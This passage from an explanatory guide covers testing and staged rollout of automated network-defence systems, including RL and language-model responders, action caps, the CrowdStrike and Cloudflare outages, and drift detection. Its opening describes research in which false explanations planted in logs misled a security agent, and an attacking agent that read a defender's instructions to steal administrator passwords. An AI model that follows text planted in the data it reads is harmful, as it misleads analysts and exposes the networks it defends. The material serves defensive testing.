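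When the researchers replaced the false explanations with standard prompt injections, which use direct commands, none of the attacks worked, and the agent identified the records as malicious in 53.6% of the trials. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 security logs per condition, also found direct commands ineffective. A company that tests only whether its agent obeys commands to ignore its rules could therefore miss the agent's vulnerability to plausible lies. The paper's attacks worked much better when the model was summarising logs than when it was classifying them or recommending a response. A wrong summary could mislead the analyst who approves the action.

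Pasquini and colleagues blocked their attacks with a filter that replaces text from outsiders with neutral labels before it reaches the agent. The filter didn't noticeably reduce the agent's performance on established tests of fault repair. Filtering may be harder in security work, because the text an attacker typed can be the best evidence of what they were doing. The filter also protects only the fields that its developers have found, and attackers can still influence counts and timings by causing real errors.

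To test an agent, the company can put false but believable explanations into every field that outsiders can write to, then compare the agent's actions on the same alert with and without them. Testers should adapt the wording after each failed attempt, as they would in an evasion test. The company can also require the agent to support each action with specific log entries, at least one of them from a source that outsiders can't write to. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, similarly describes a summary nobody can trace back to log lines and times as unsafe to act on.

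The machine that runs the defending agent needs testing too. In an experiment in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent read the defending agent's instructions on a computer they shared. The instructions contained administrator passwords for every protected machine, and the attacker used them to bypass the defences entirely. A responder that can isolate any machine needs powerful credentials, so testers should try to steal them.

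### Defenders that learn in a simulator

Some responders choose their own actions instead of following a fixed rule. Researchers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Training on a live network would be dangerous, so researchers use simulators. One of these, CybORG, is the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions between automated defenders. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the first two challenges used a small company network and the third used a network of drones.

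*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the winner of the first challenge averaged −8.09 in the hardest setting, over 1,000 simulated attacks of 100 steps each. A perfect score was 0, and the defender lost 10 points for each step in which the main operational server was compromised. The paper concludes that on average the server was never compromised, but a low average loss doesn't rule out rare, serious compromises. If the attacker had held the server for 50 steps in ten of the 1,000 runs, that would have added only 5 points to the average loss.

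*Beyond CAGE* (2022) lists three simple baselines from the second challenge: a defender that did nothing, one that acted at random and one that only restored machines. A standard reinforcement-learning agent clearly beat all three. However, *CybORG++* (2024) found that several defensive actions in the challenge's simulator didn't work as intended, that only some kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty, and that defenders sometimes couldn't see an attack. Agents may have adapted to these faults.

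In the fourth challenge, which Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues describe in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, several defenders share a larger network, and simulated staff keep working during the attack. The defenders can inspect machines, remove malicious programs, restore a machine from a clean copy, set up decoys and block traffic between zones. Restoring a machine takes it out of use for a while. The defenders lose points when staff can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker does damage. The score therefore includes some of the harm the response causes, which a detection score leaves out.

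Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reproduced the published results of two leading defenders, then made the attacker take over machines faster and spend more of its time disrupting services. Each score is an average over 100 runs of 500 steps.

| Defender | Standard attacker | Attacker focused on disruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |

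Losses rose about sixfold for both defenders. Part of that increase must come from the new attacker being more destructive, so it doesn't measure how much worse the defenders performed. Running the new attacker against an undefended network would help separate the two effects.

In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to plan attacks by letting it practise against the defenders. The scores of four CAGE 4 defenders worsened by an average of 628%, and a defender in another simulator, CyberWheel, lost more than 99% of its reward. A real attacker is unlikely to get that much practice against a company's defender, but Rice and colleagues caused similarly large losses with an attacker they designed by hand. A company's testers should therefore change the attacker's goals and speed before they pay to train an attacker.

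The scores also need careful interpretation. CAGE 4 silently discards an order to a defender that is still busy with its last action, but it deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, even a discarded one. KEEP normally checks whether a defender is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched that check off, KEEP's score fell by almost 100 points, nearly all of it for restorations that never happened. Even with the check on, restoration penalties made up 41.4% of KEEP's loss.

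By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of its restorations were correct. A hand-written rule got 65.2% right and recovered more machines, but scored about 333 points lower when it sent orders without waiting for busy defenders. A company that chose by score alone would have picked the responder that more often wiped the wrong machine. Small differences in score also mean little, because two identical copies of KEEP differed by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 scenarios, more than the 4.65 points between the top two entries on the leaderboard.

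### Language-model defenders

Language models are attractive as responders because they need no training in the simulator and can explain their choices. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared them with KEEP in CAGE 4. Across several scripted attackers, a team of defenders running GPT-4o-mini scored worse, averaging −2,547 against −493 for a team running a version of KEEP. The language models also took 78 minutes to do work that KEEP finished in 45 seconds. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting critical services, they scored worse than no defender.

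The comparison favoured KEEP, which had trained in this simulator, while the language models received only a description of the task, without the simulator's scoring rules. Each experiment had only two runs, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model chosen partly for its speed, so the result is a poor guide to current models. The comparison with an undefended network is still worth copying because, unlike a ranking of responders, it can show that a responder does more harm than good.

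Castro and colleagues also doubted that the score reflected security in that case, because the attacker had gained extensive control of the network. The score mainly penalises lost service. An attacker who quietly copies files may lower the defender's score only slightly, so testers need to measure attack progress separately from disruption.

In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026), an agent built on a small language model recovered from incidents 23% faster than larger general-purpose models. The test used recorded incidents rather than a working network, and the paper lists more realistic timings among the improvements still needed, so the result doesn't establish how long real users would have waited.

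### From one network to another

A responder that does well in one simulator may do badly in another. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, measured this with attacking agents. They translated the inputs and actions into a common form, but an agent that won 99.1% of the time in the simulator where it trained won only 47.4% of the time in a second one. In a third simulator it never won. Also aligning the data from the two simulators raised its win rate there to 100%, although over only 20 runs. Defenders may transfer better or worse than attackers, but they also face inputs and actions that differ between networks.

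Evidence from real networks is scarce. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) found that a learned defender could beat hand-written policies in simulation, but left the effect of moving it to a real network for later work. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its response policy through reinforcement learning. Companies mostly automate responses with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a particular alert appears.

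A playbook can also be wrong, but testers can check its rules one at a time. An agent that chooses among many actions may combine them in ways nobody has tested. The company could begin by letting the agent choose only among actions that have each passed their own gate, and then test it on sequences of those actions.

### Limits outside the model

Testing can't prove that a responder will always choose correctly, so the company also needs to limit the damage from a wrong choice. The limits should be in the firewall or in the software that carries out the actions, where a faulty or manipulated model can't change them. Testers can then check each limit by sending deliberately bad orders, without waiting for the model to make a mistake.

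One limit is a list of protected assets that the system may not cut off without approval. It would normally include the login servers, the payroll server, important suppliers' addresses and the accounts that services run under. Testers should order an action against every item and confirm that the system refuses. They should also try indirect routes, such as blocking the part of the network that contains a protected server. Because the system can't cut off these assets itself, an alert about one of them has to reach a person quickly.

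A cap on actions per hour limits the scale of a mistake. But if a cap of 20 resets at the start of each hour, the system can isolate 20 machines at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00. A rolling cap, which always counts the previous 60 minutes, prevents this. The company can choose the number from its own records. If it has never needed to isolate more than four machines in an hour, a cap of 20 leaves plenty of room.

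Blocks that expire limit how long a mistake lasts. With a cap of 20 isolations an hour and an expiry of four hours, no more than 80 machines can be isolated at once. That holds only if renewals count towards the cap, since a system that automatically renewed every isolation could keep adding machines. Expiry also releases compromised machines, so someone has to review each case before the block ends. To test expiry, the company can shut down the responder while a block is active and check that the block still ends on time.

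Undoing an action can fail in ways that are easy to miss when reviewing a written plan. Isolating a laptop may also cut off the connection needed to send the order to reconnect it, or staff may need to log in through a server that the system has just isolated to reverse an action. Testers should reverse an hour's actions at once, using only the tools and staff available at night. Some actions can't be fully undone. Restoring a machine from a clean copy destroys any work saved on it since the copy was made, so it needs stricter checks than isolation.

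The company also has to decide what an inline device does when the detector fails. It can fail open, which lets traffic pass, or fail closed, which stops it. Suppose a public website earns $10,000 an hour and the detector is down for 30 minutes. Failing closed costs $5,000 in lost sales. If the detector would have stopped an attack costing $1 million, failing closed is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack in that half-hour is above 0.5%. The chance is probably lower than that on an ordinary day, but an attacker who can crash the detector can choose when it fails, which makes an attack during the failure much more likely. However, if the device fails closed, the same attacker can take the website offline by crashing the detector.

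Whether the device should fail open or fail closed depends on what is behind it. Failing open usually suits a public website, while failing closed may suit a remote login page for administrators if they have another way in. Testers should crash the detector, overload it and cut its connection, then check that the device behaves as intended and alerts someone. They should also feed the detector old or corrupted data, because its failure may go unnoticed if it keeps producing scores from bad input.

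An agent also fails if it keeps repeating an action that doesn't work. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a control system that limited the number of retries by cloud engineering agents. Every run in its evaluation ended in either a verified result or a logged failure. An automated responder could follow the same rule, with a person taking over after each logged failure.

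### Two thousand machines in ten minutes

Suppose the company has 5,000 machines, and a fault in the detector, perhaps after a bad update, makes it flag 2,000 healthy ones in ten minutes. The system is allowed to isolate up to 20 machines automatically in any one-hour period. At 200 flags a minute, it reaches that limit in six seconds.

Assume that staff recognise the fault after 30 minutes, and that ten people then reconnect machines at two minutes each:

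| | No cap | Cap of 20 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines isolated | 2,000 | 20 |
| Last machine reconnected | After about 7 hours | After 34 minutes |
| Total time lost | About 7,500 machine-hours | 11 machine-hours |

If the system queues the other 1,980 machines and isolates 20 more every hour, the mistake will continue for another 99 hours unless someone stops it. Once the system reaches the cap, it should therefore cancel the queued orders, suspend automatic isolation and call a person. It should also present the flags as one incident, since reviewing 1,980 separate alerts at two minutes each would take 66 hours.

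The cap limits only the number of machines, and the first 20 could include the most important ones. The protected list is the main safeguard against that. The company could also give each machine a weight, so that isolating a shared server counts as much toward the cap as isolating ten laptops.

A cap also makes the system less likely to stop a real attack during the fault. If one of the 2,000 flagged machines were compromised and the flags came in random order, the chance that it would be among the first 20 would be 1%. The company has to rely on its analysts and other controls until someone fixes the detector.

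### An attacker who uses up the cap

A cap of 20 isolations per hour limits the harm a faulty detector can do to the company, but an attacker could exploit it. They could provoke 20 isolations and then start the real attack, knowing that the system can't isolate anything else until the hour is up.

The company can make the cap harder to exhaust. It could reserve five of the 20 isolations for servers and limit each office to three, so that noise from one part of the network can't use up all 20. Other actions can have their own caps, so the system could still block outside addresses or hold connections after it runs out of isolations. An attacker could try to exhaust those caps too, but would need more machines or addresses and would create more alerts.

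Reaching the cap on automatic isolations is a useful warning. If the company has never had more than four genuine isolations in an hour, 20 mean that either the detector has failed or something serious is happening, and someone needs to respond immediately in both cases. The warning is much less useful to a company with nobody on call at night, which may need a safe default when the cap is reached, such as closing remote access to its most sensitive servers until morning.

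Removing the cap would also let an attacker do more damage. Someone who can provoke 20 isolations may be able to provoke 2,000, in which case the company's own defences would isolate 40% of its machines.

A fast-spreading infection is a harder case, because all 2,000 flags may be correct. The cap then lets the system isolate 20 infected machines while 1,980 others stay connected. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how likely mass false alarms and real outbreaks are. Suppose wrongly isolating 2,000 machines costs $1 million more than wrongly isolating 20, and the cap adds $5 million in damage during a real outbreak. The cap then reduces the expected loss only if mass false alarms, including provoked ones, are more than five times as likely as real outbreaks.

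The company can improve those odds by letting an authorised person lift the cap with a single decision. If that takes five minutes, the cap delays a full response to an outbreak by about five minutes instead of preventing it. The person must be able to tell an outbreak from a fault in that time, so the system should show evidence from outside the detector, such as whether the flagged machines have started contacting each other.

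Testers can measure all of this by provoking 20 isolations, launching a staged attack straight afterwards, and comparing its progress with that of the same attack when none of the cap has been used. They should run the test once during working hours and once at night. If the attack reaches its goal only at night, the company can allow automatic isolation during the day and find night cover before extending it to those hours.

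## From observing to recommending to acting

A system can pass every staged test and still fail on the live network, which contains machines and habits that the testers didn't know about. A company should therefore extend the system's authority in stages, starting where a failure would do the least harm. The table shows five stages, with illustrative limits, for a system that blocks outside addresses for an hour.

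| Stage | What it can newly reveal | Evidence needed to advance | Who decides to advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline test | Errors on recorded traffic, easy evasions and faulty responses | The pass marks for each of those tests | Head of security operations |
| Shadow mode | Whether the whole system works on live traffic | At most 19 wrong blocks in 28 days, and enough staged attacks flagged | Head of security operations |
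| Recommendation with human approval | How people and software react to real blocks | Few sound rejections, and analysts who catch planted errors | Owners of the affected machines |
| Automatic action on 250 low-risk laptops | What happens when nobody checks first | A month without serious harm, and every block reversed on time | Owners of the next group of machines |
| Wider authority | Problems that appear only at scale or on unusual machines | The same evidence again for each new group | The manager responsible for the services at risk |

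The vendor and the team that built the detector should supply evidence but not make these decisions, since both have an interest in seeing it advance. The owners of the affected machines are better placed to decide because they bear the consequences of a wrong block.

### What shadow mode misses

In shadow mode, the detector scores live traffic but can't act on it, and the system records what the detector would have done. This can reveal problems that tests on recorded traffic can't, such as sensors dropping packets when the network is busy or scores arriving a minute after most connections have ended.

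Analysts then investigate each recorded block. If the limit is one wrong block a day, finding 19 or fewer in 28 days would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, provided the errors are independent. A pass mark of 28 would be too lenient, because a detector exactly at the limit would pass about half the time.

The record also has to include every connection that a block would have refused. Suppose the detector flags one connection to a supplier's ordering website, and staff make 40 other connections to the site in the next hour that it doesn't flag. Blocking the site for that hour would have stopped those 40 as well.

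The first blind spot is how users, software and attackers would react to a block, since nothing is blocked during the test. Users have nothing to complain about, so a wrong decision comes to light only if an analyst recognises it. On the live network, a backup program that can't reach its server might retry hundreds of times a minute, and the failed connections could look like a scan and trigger a second action. Attackers have no reason to change their methods during the test, so the detector may catch fewer of them once blocking begins.

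The second is that missed attacks stay unlabelled, because analysts investigate only what the detector flags. In the running example, it flags 95 malicious flows a day and misses five. If it missed 500 instead, the record of would-be blocks would be the same. Checking unflagged flows at random is unlikely to find a missed attack at this base rate, since a sample of 10,000 would have only a 0.5% chance of including one of the five. The company can learn more by running staged attacks during the shadow period and by checking whether the detector flagged incidents that staff discovered in other ways.

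### From approval to automatic action

When the system starts recommending blocks, the ones that analysts approve take effect, and the company can see which of them interrupt something important. Each recommendation that an analyst rightly rejects would have been a wrong automatic block, so rejections also give a count of errors. That count is useful only if the analysts also catch the deliberately wrong recommendations described earlier. Even careful analysts will mostly approve the clearest cases, so the effects of blocking in doubtful cases remain unknown.

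The company should also record how long approval takes. If analysts decide within five minutes, day and night, and an attacker can do little damage in that time, the company has little to gain from automatic blocking and can stay at this stage indefinitely.

The company could first allow automatic blocking on 250 laptops chosen at random from its low-risk machines. IT volunteers would be a poor choice because they might fix problems that would leave other staff stuck. Random selection also lets the company compare help-desk calls from these laptops with calls from similar ones outside the trial.

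A trial this small will probably reveal common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a fault affects 1% of machines, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 250 will have it. If it affects one machine in 1,000, the chance is only 22%. Even if the system makes no wrong blocks on 5% of the machines for a month, the rule of three implies that it could still make about two a day across the company. The system should therefore stay in shadow mode on the other 4,750 machines to gather evidence about how often it would be wrong.

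Widening the detector's authority can mean letting it act on more machines, block traffic for longer or take a different action, and the company needs to decide on each separately. It also needs to wait long enough between groups of machines for rare problems to appear, such as one that affects only the month-end payroll run.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

These stages may not protect a company if later updates bypass them. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a security program that runs on customers' computers, uses both machine-learning models and Rapid Response Content, a set of pattern-matching rules that CrowdStrike can update without changing the sensor's code.

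In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a type of rule for attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs exchange data. This rule type had 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), testing missed the mismatch because all 12 fixed cases in the automated tests had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The first four rules that CrowdStrike released, in March and April, also worked as expected.

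At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike began releasing two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. Its validation software had passed both rules on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. When a sensor tried to read the missing 21st value, it read past the end of its input data and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then the update had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. VentureBeat reports 5,078 cancelled flights. Withdrawing the update didn't repair machines that had already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. That number normally varies by about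 1% from week to week.

A test with a specific value in the 21st field would have exposed the fault. Running the new rules on a few ordinary computers before release very probably would have exposed it too. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the rule type in March, but its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company released the July rules based on that test, its trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases.

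CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor's code in stages, first internally and then to early adopters. Customers could also keep their machines one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to Rapid Response Content, which CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *‘More Oversight’ Now In Place To Prevent Repeat Of Massive IT Outage*.

CrowdStrike says it has since corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it. It says it now tests every field with a specific value, tests each new rule before release, and sends rules to successively larger groups of machines. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different update schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or keep a machine on a particular content version, and that the sensor can detect repeated crashes and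 switch the computer to a safe mode.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers can write rules that block requests based on that score. The model needs a feature file, which lists its input features. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network to keep the detector up to date with new bots.

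Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November, which caused the query that built the feature file to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates took the file over the software's limit of 200. The proxy, which handles customers' traffic, had no safe way to deal with the error. From 11:28, visitors to many websites saw error pages.

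Traffic kept flowing for customers who were still on an older version of the proxy, but every request got a meaningless bot score of zero. Rules that blocked bots worked as written, so they also blocked large numbers of legitimate visitors.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, yet Cloudflare didn't stop distributing the bad file until 14:24. The database change was reaching one part of the system at a time, so some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made Cloudflare suspect an attack. Its status page, hosted elsewhere, also happened to go down. Engineers restored an older file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. All services were back by 17:06.

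Releasing the database change gradually didn't protect customers, because each bad file still went to the entire network at once. A test that gave the proxy a file with 201 features would have revealed the fault. Sending the real file to a small part of the network first would probably have limited the damage.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company released software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration changes everywhere within seconds. By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended staged release to configuration changes on the products that handle customer traffic, with automatic reversal if a change causes problems. If the proxy can't read a new feature file, it now keeps using the old one, or lets traffic through if there is no old one. Cloudflare expects that the same fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems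 caught it.

### What the gate has to cover

A more accurate or better-calibrated model would not have prevented either outage. CrowdStrike's faulty rules were separate from its machine-learning models, and the computers crashed before the sensor could classify anything as malicious or benign. Cloudflare's outage happened because the file its model depended on was unusable, not because the model misclassified people as bots.

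A gate that tests only the model would therefore have missed both faults. The gate needs to cover everything that can change the control action or stop the traffic, including the feature software, configuration files, thresholds, response rules and the way updates reach machines. In the running example, a new threshold should go to a few machines first, as a new model would.

The company can check data as they enter the detector, because it can't repeat the full set of tests whenever someone changes a database permission and may not know that the database affects the detector. If a feature file is too long, or every score is suddenly zero, the system should reject the data and suspend automatic blocking. Testers should try each kind of bad data separately, because checks that catch an empty file might miss a file full of duplicates.

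### A system that already acts

Microsoft's Defender security products include a system called automatic attack disruption. Microsoft says the system combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls and contains them without waiting for approval. It relies on the whole incident, whereas simpler blocking tools may act on one suspicious address or file.

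| Action | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Contain device | Blocks communication with a suspicious device |
| Isolate device (in preview) | Cuts a compromised device off from most of the network, but keeps its link to security services |
| Disable user | Suspends a compromised account |
| Contain user | Leaves the account active, but stops an attacker from using it on protected devices |

Administrators can reverse an action by finding it in a list of past actions and choosing "Undo", according to Microsoft's instructions for small businesses. Isolation also has a time limit, and staff can end it early. Customers can exclude particular accounts, devices and addresses from automatic containment, though Microsoft recommends against this because it can make the system less effective. The warning is reasonable, but a hospital may still be right to exclude its records server, given the harm an unnecessary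 outage would do.

Microsoft tests new detectors in "audit mode", apparently a form of shadow mode, before releasing them gradually. It states a confidence level of at least 99% for containment actions, meaning precision on real production data. Customers have to trust Microsoft on this figure, because its own models and experts decide which detections were correct, and its description doesn't give the number of actions or a separate figure for each type. It also doesn't give recall, so a customer can't tell how many attacks the system fails to act on.

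A single customer would struggle to check the precision claim. By the rule of three, it would need to review about 300 independent actions without finding an error, which would take 60 years at five actions a year. A buyer could ask Microsoft how many actions of each type were reviewed and what rule was used to judge whether an action was correct. The buyer should also start with low-risk machines, because precision across all customers doesn't show what depends on a particular server.

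Microsoft also describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which the system isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first alert. That figure excludes any time between the user opening the malicious file and the alert. Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, and the first alert at 09:23:20. The attacker may therefore have had about three and a half to 55 minutes before the isolation, though a second table in the same account puts the opening of the file at about the time of the alert. Microsoft argues that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal credentials, but it chose the example, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the isolation.

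### When a threat can't wait

The main objection to staged release is that attackers can exploit a new weakness while most machines wait for protection. That delay can do harm, but a company can compare this harm with the harm a faulty update would do.

Suppose an update that crashed all 5,000 of the company's machines would cost $2 million, and one update in 1,000 has such a fault. Sending each update to 5% of machines first would avoid 95% of that loss, saving an average of $1,900 per update. During a four-hour first stage, there might be a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million attack that only the update would have stopped. The delay would then cost an average of $100 per update, much less than the staged release saves.

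During an outbreak, that chance might rise to 1 in 50, and a four-hour delay would cost $20,000. Releasing the update everywhere at once would be better than waiting four hours, but waiting ten minutes would be better than either. If the risk of attack is spread evenly over the four hours, a ten-minute delay costs about $830. If three-quarters of serious faults appear within those ten minutes, the short stage saves about $1,425.

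These figures are made up, but some evidence suggests that serious faults can appear quickly. Cloudflare's automated test detected the November problem three minutes after the first errors. A second Cloudflare outage, on 5 December 2025, became apparent about as quickly, and it began during the response to an urgent threat.

To protect customers from a critical weakness in React, a widely used tool for building websites, Cloudflare engineers were gradually releasing a change that let the company's firewall inspect larger requests (Cloudflare, 2025). They noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size, so they turned the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds. This second change exposed an old bug in one version of the proxy, and websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. Automated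 alerts led staff to declare an incident three minutes after the second change.

Cloudflare was therefore already releasing the urgent protection in stages, and the outage came from a supporting change that seemed harmless. It made that change with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, which it had never used on this type of rule. A company that plans to rely on an emergency control needs to test it beforehand on everything it might have to switch off.

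CrowdStrike's July update also gives little reason to skip the stages. It was a routine update meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and an hour's delay would probably have done customers very little harm. Cloudflare reached a similar conclusion about its own network, calling near-instant changes useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

A company can still prepare a fast path for real emergencies. The limits below are illustrative.

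| | Normal release | Fast path | Skipping the stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What may change | Anything within the gate's scope | One rule against one named threat, with blocks of up to an hour | Anything |
| Tests | The full set | Load the rule on each type of machine, run it on yesterday's traffic and practise removing it | None |
| First group | 5% of machines for at least a day | 5% of machines for ten minutes | Every machine |
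| Expiry | 90 days | 24 hours, unless the rule passes the full tests | None |

Running the rule on yesterday's traffic may take only a few minutes. If the rule flags none of the roughly 10 million benign flows, and the flows are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the rule will cause no more than about three wrong blocks a day. The company might accept that rate for 24 hours during an outbreak. But the test can't show how the rule will behave during the month-end payroll run, which is a good reason for the rule to expire.

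The fast path shouldn't be available for a newly trained model. A rule against one exploit affects only traffic that matches it, while a new model can change the score of every flow on the network. The company should also name the people who may use the fast path and count how often they do. If they use it every week, it has become the normal way to release updates, and most updates will get only the shorter tests.

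## What should trigger a re-test

The test results that justify a system's authority to act go out of date. In the running example, the authority expires after 90 days, but a merger or a newly published evasion can make the results obsolete within a day. The company therefore also needs re-test triggers. These are events or measurements, set in advance, that suspend or reduce the system's authority until it passes specified tests again. If the company waits until something goes wrong to decide what counts as serious, the people who rely on the system will probably argue for leaving it on.

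| What has changed | Observable signal | Tests to repeat | Authority in the meantime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | New version number | All of them | The old version keeps its authority and the new one runs in shadow mode |
| Features or data pipeline | New software version, missing values, or every score suddenly zero | Old and new features on the same traffic, then false positives and staged attacks | Suspend every action that depends on the data |
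| Threshold | Changed setting | False positives if it is lower, recall and evasion if it is higher | Keep the old threshold |
| Response rule | Changed setting | Response, protected list and reversal | Suspend the changed action only |
| Network | New office, new software, or a shift in traffic | False positives on the new traffic, and response tests for new dependencies | Suspend actions on the affected machines |
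| Attackers | Published evasion, or an attack that staff found and the detector missed | That evasion and close variants | Keep blocking, but stop closing related alerts |
| Measured performance | Too many wrongful blocks, or too many missed test attacks | Those related to the cause, or all of them if nobody finds it | Suspend the action that is failing |
| Only time | Expiry date | False positives on recent traffic, and a new adaptive search | Ends on that date unless the system passes |

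It is often better to suspend only the automated actions that a problem affects than to turn the detector off. If someone publishes a way to hide password guessing, the detector will miss more attacks, but its blocks will be no more likely to hit legitimate users. Suspending the blocks would only help the attackers it still catches. The company should suspend any action that relies on the detector correctly judging traffic benign, such as a triage agent closing password-guessing alerts. A rise in wrongful blocks is a reason to suspend blocking, though the agent may still be fit to close alerts.

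### Full and targeted re-tests

A full re-test repeats the offline tests, the adaptive evasion search, the response tests and the shadow period, which alone takes 28 days in the running example. If every change required a full re-test, staff would put off useful updates or stop reporting small ones. A targeted re-test repeats only the tests whose results the change could affect.

Sometimes the company can work out in advance which tests to repeat. If it raises the threshold and changes nothing else, the system will flag only flows it would have flagged before, so false positives can't increase and only recall and evasion need testing. For most other changes, the company has to check the effect. NIST (2026) warns in a draft that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The company can run the old and new versions on the same month of recorded traffic and the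 same staged attacks. If every decision matches, a targeted re-test is probably enough. If a few hundred differ, analysts can review those before the company decides how much to re-test.

The company should compare each update with the last version that passed a full re-test, not with the previous version. If it accepted any update that raised wrong blocks by no more than 10% over the previous version, ten updates in a row could multiply wrong blocks by about 2.6.

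### How drift detection works

A new model has a version number, but a network can change without anyone announcing it. Drift is change over time in traffic or attacks that makes past test results a poor guide to present performance. A company can look for it in five steps:

1. Save a reference sample of the traffic on which the detector passed its tests.
2. Compare the features of each day's traffic with the reference.
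3. Compare the scores, especially the number of flows just above and below each threshold.
4. Count how often the detector abstains, using a method such as Transcendent.
5. Have analysts review a random sample of the system's actions and record how many were wrong.

A common tool for the second step is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares one feature at a time:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_now(x)|

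D is the largest gap between F(x) in the reference sample and F(x) now, where F(x) is the share of flows with a value of x or less. If 60% of flows carried 10 kilobytes or less in the reference sample and 45% do now, D is at least 0.15. The company should set its alarm by the size of the gap, not by statistical significance. With 10 million independent flows in each sample, a gap of only 0.06 percentage points would be significant at the usual 5% level, so an alarm based on significance would go off almost every day.

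The first four steps need no labels and can give a warning within hours. Only the fifth measures mistakes directly, and it may take a week or more to produce enough cases.

### Drift without errors and errors without drift

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, separate two kinds of drift. If x is a flow's features and y its correct label, then:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

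P(x) can change while P(y | x) stays the same. If the company opens an office whose staff make a lot of video calls, the mix of traffic shifts, but a video call is still benign. A detector that already classifies video calls correctly will make no more mistakes per call. Overall performance can still fall if a kind of traffic that the detector has always misclassified goes from rare to common, so Han and colleagues overstate the case when they say that a change in P(x) alone does not lower performance.

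A change in P(y | x) means that the correct verdict for the same features has changed. For example, attackers might start using the remote-support program that the company's own IT staff use. Flows from the program look the same as last month, but some are now malicious. A monitor that tracks only features can't detect this change.

Attacks can also change completely without noticeably changing the traffic as a whole. If all 100 malicious flows a day in the running example took a new form that the detector missed, recall would fall from 95% to zero, but only 0.001% of the traffic would have changed, which is too little for any comparison of the whole day's traffic to distinguish from ordinary variation.

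### Drift detectors and their results

Some drift detectors examine each flow separately, so a few unusual ones don't get lost among millions. One of these is CADE, the system whose scores collapsed in an earlier section when researchers removed the time of each flow. Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, train a neural network to compress each item into a few numbers, so that items from the same class end up close together and different classes end up far apart. For a new item, CADE measures the distance d_i to the centre of each known class i and calculates:

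A_i = |d_i − median distance in class i| / MAD_i

MAD_i measures how much distances normally vary within the class. If A_i is above 3.5 for every class, CADE marks the item as drifting. Suppose benign flows typically lie 2.0 from their centre, with a MAD of 0.2. A flow at a distance of 3.0 would have an A_i of 5, so it wouldn't fit the benign class.

Ordinary confidence scores can be very high for an unfamiliar attack because they must add up to 1 across the known classes. CADE avoids this weakness. Its average F1 score for finding unseen attack types in network data was 0.96, compared with 0.65 for Transcend. On a security company's malware collection, it scored 0.95 when trained on 10 families and tested on 160 new ones.

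The malware result is more persuasive than the network result, which depended heavily on the time of each flow. CADE also mainly looks for new classes, so it may miss a familiar attack that has changed gradually. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) adds that because CADE measures distance with a separate model, it can overlook changes in the patterns the classifier relies on.

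Han and colleagues' system, OWAD, monitors the detector's output instead. It calibrates the scores, tests whether their distribution has shifted, picks out the items that contribute most to the shift, and sends them to an analyst to label. It then updates the detector while limiting how much the parameters that matter most for older traffic can change. The team tried it for 18 weeks on logs from a Chinese power company's control systems. The table shows weekly false alarms on three devices.

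| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, without an update | Week 18, after an update in week 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update, because OWAD found no shift |
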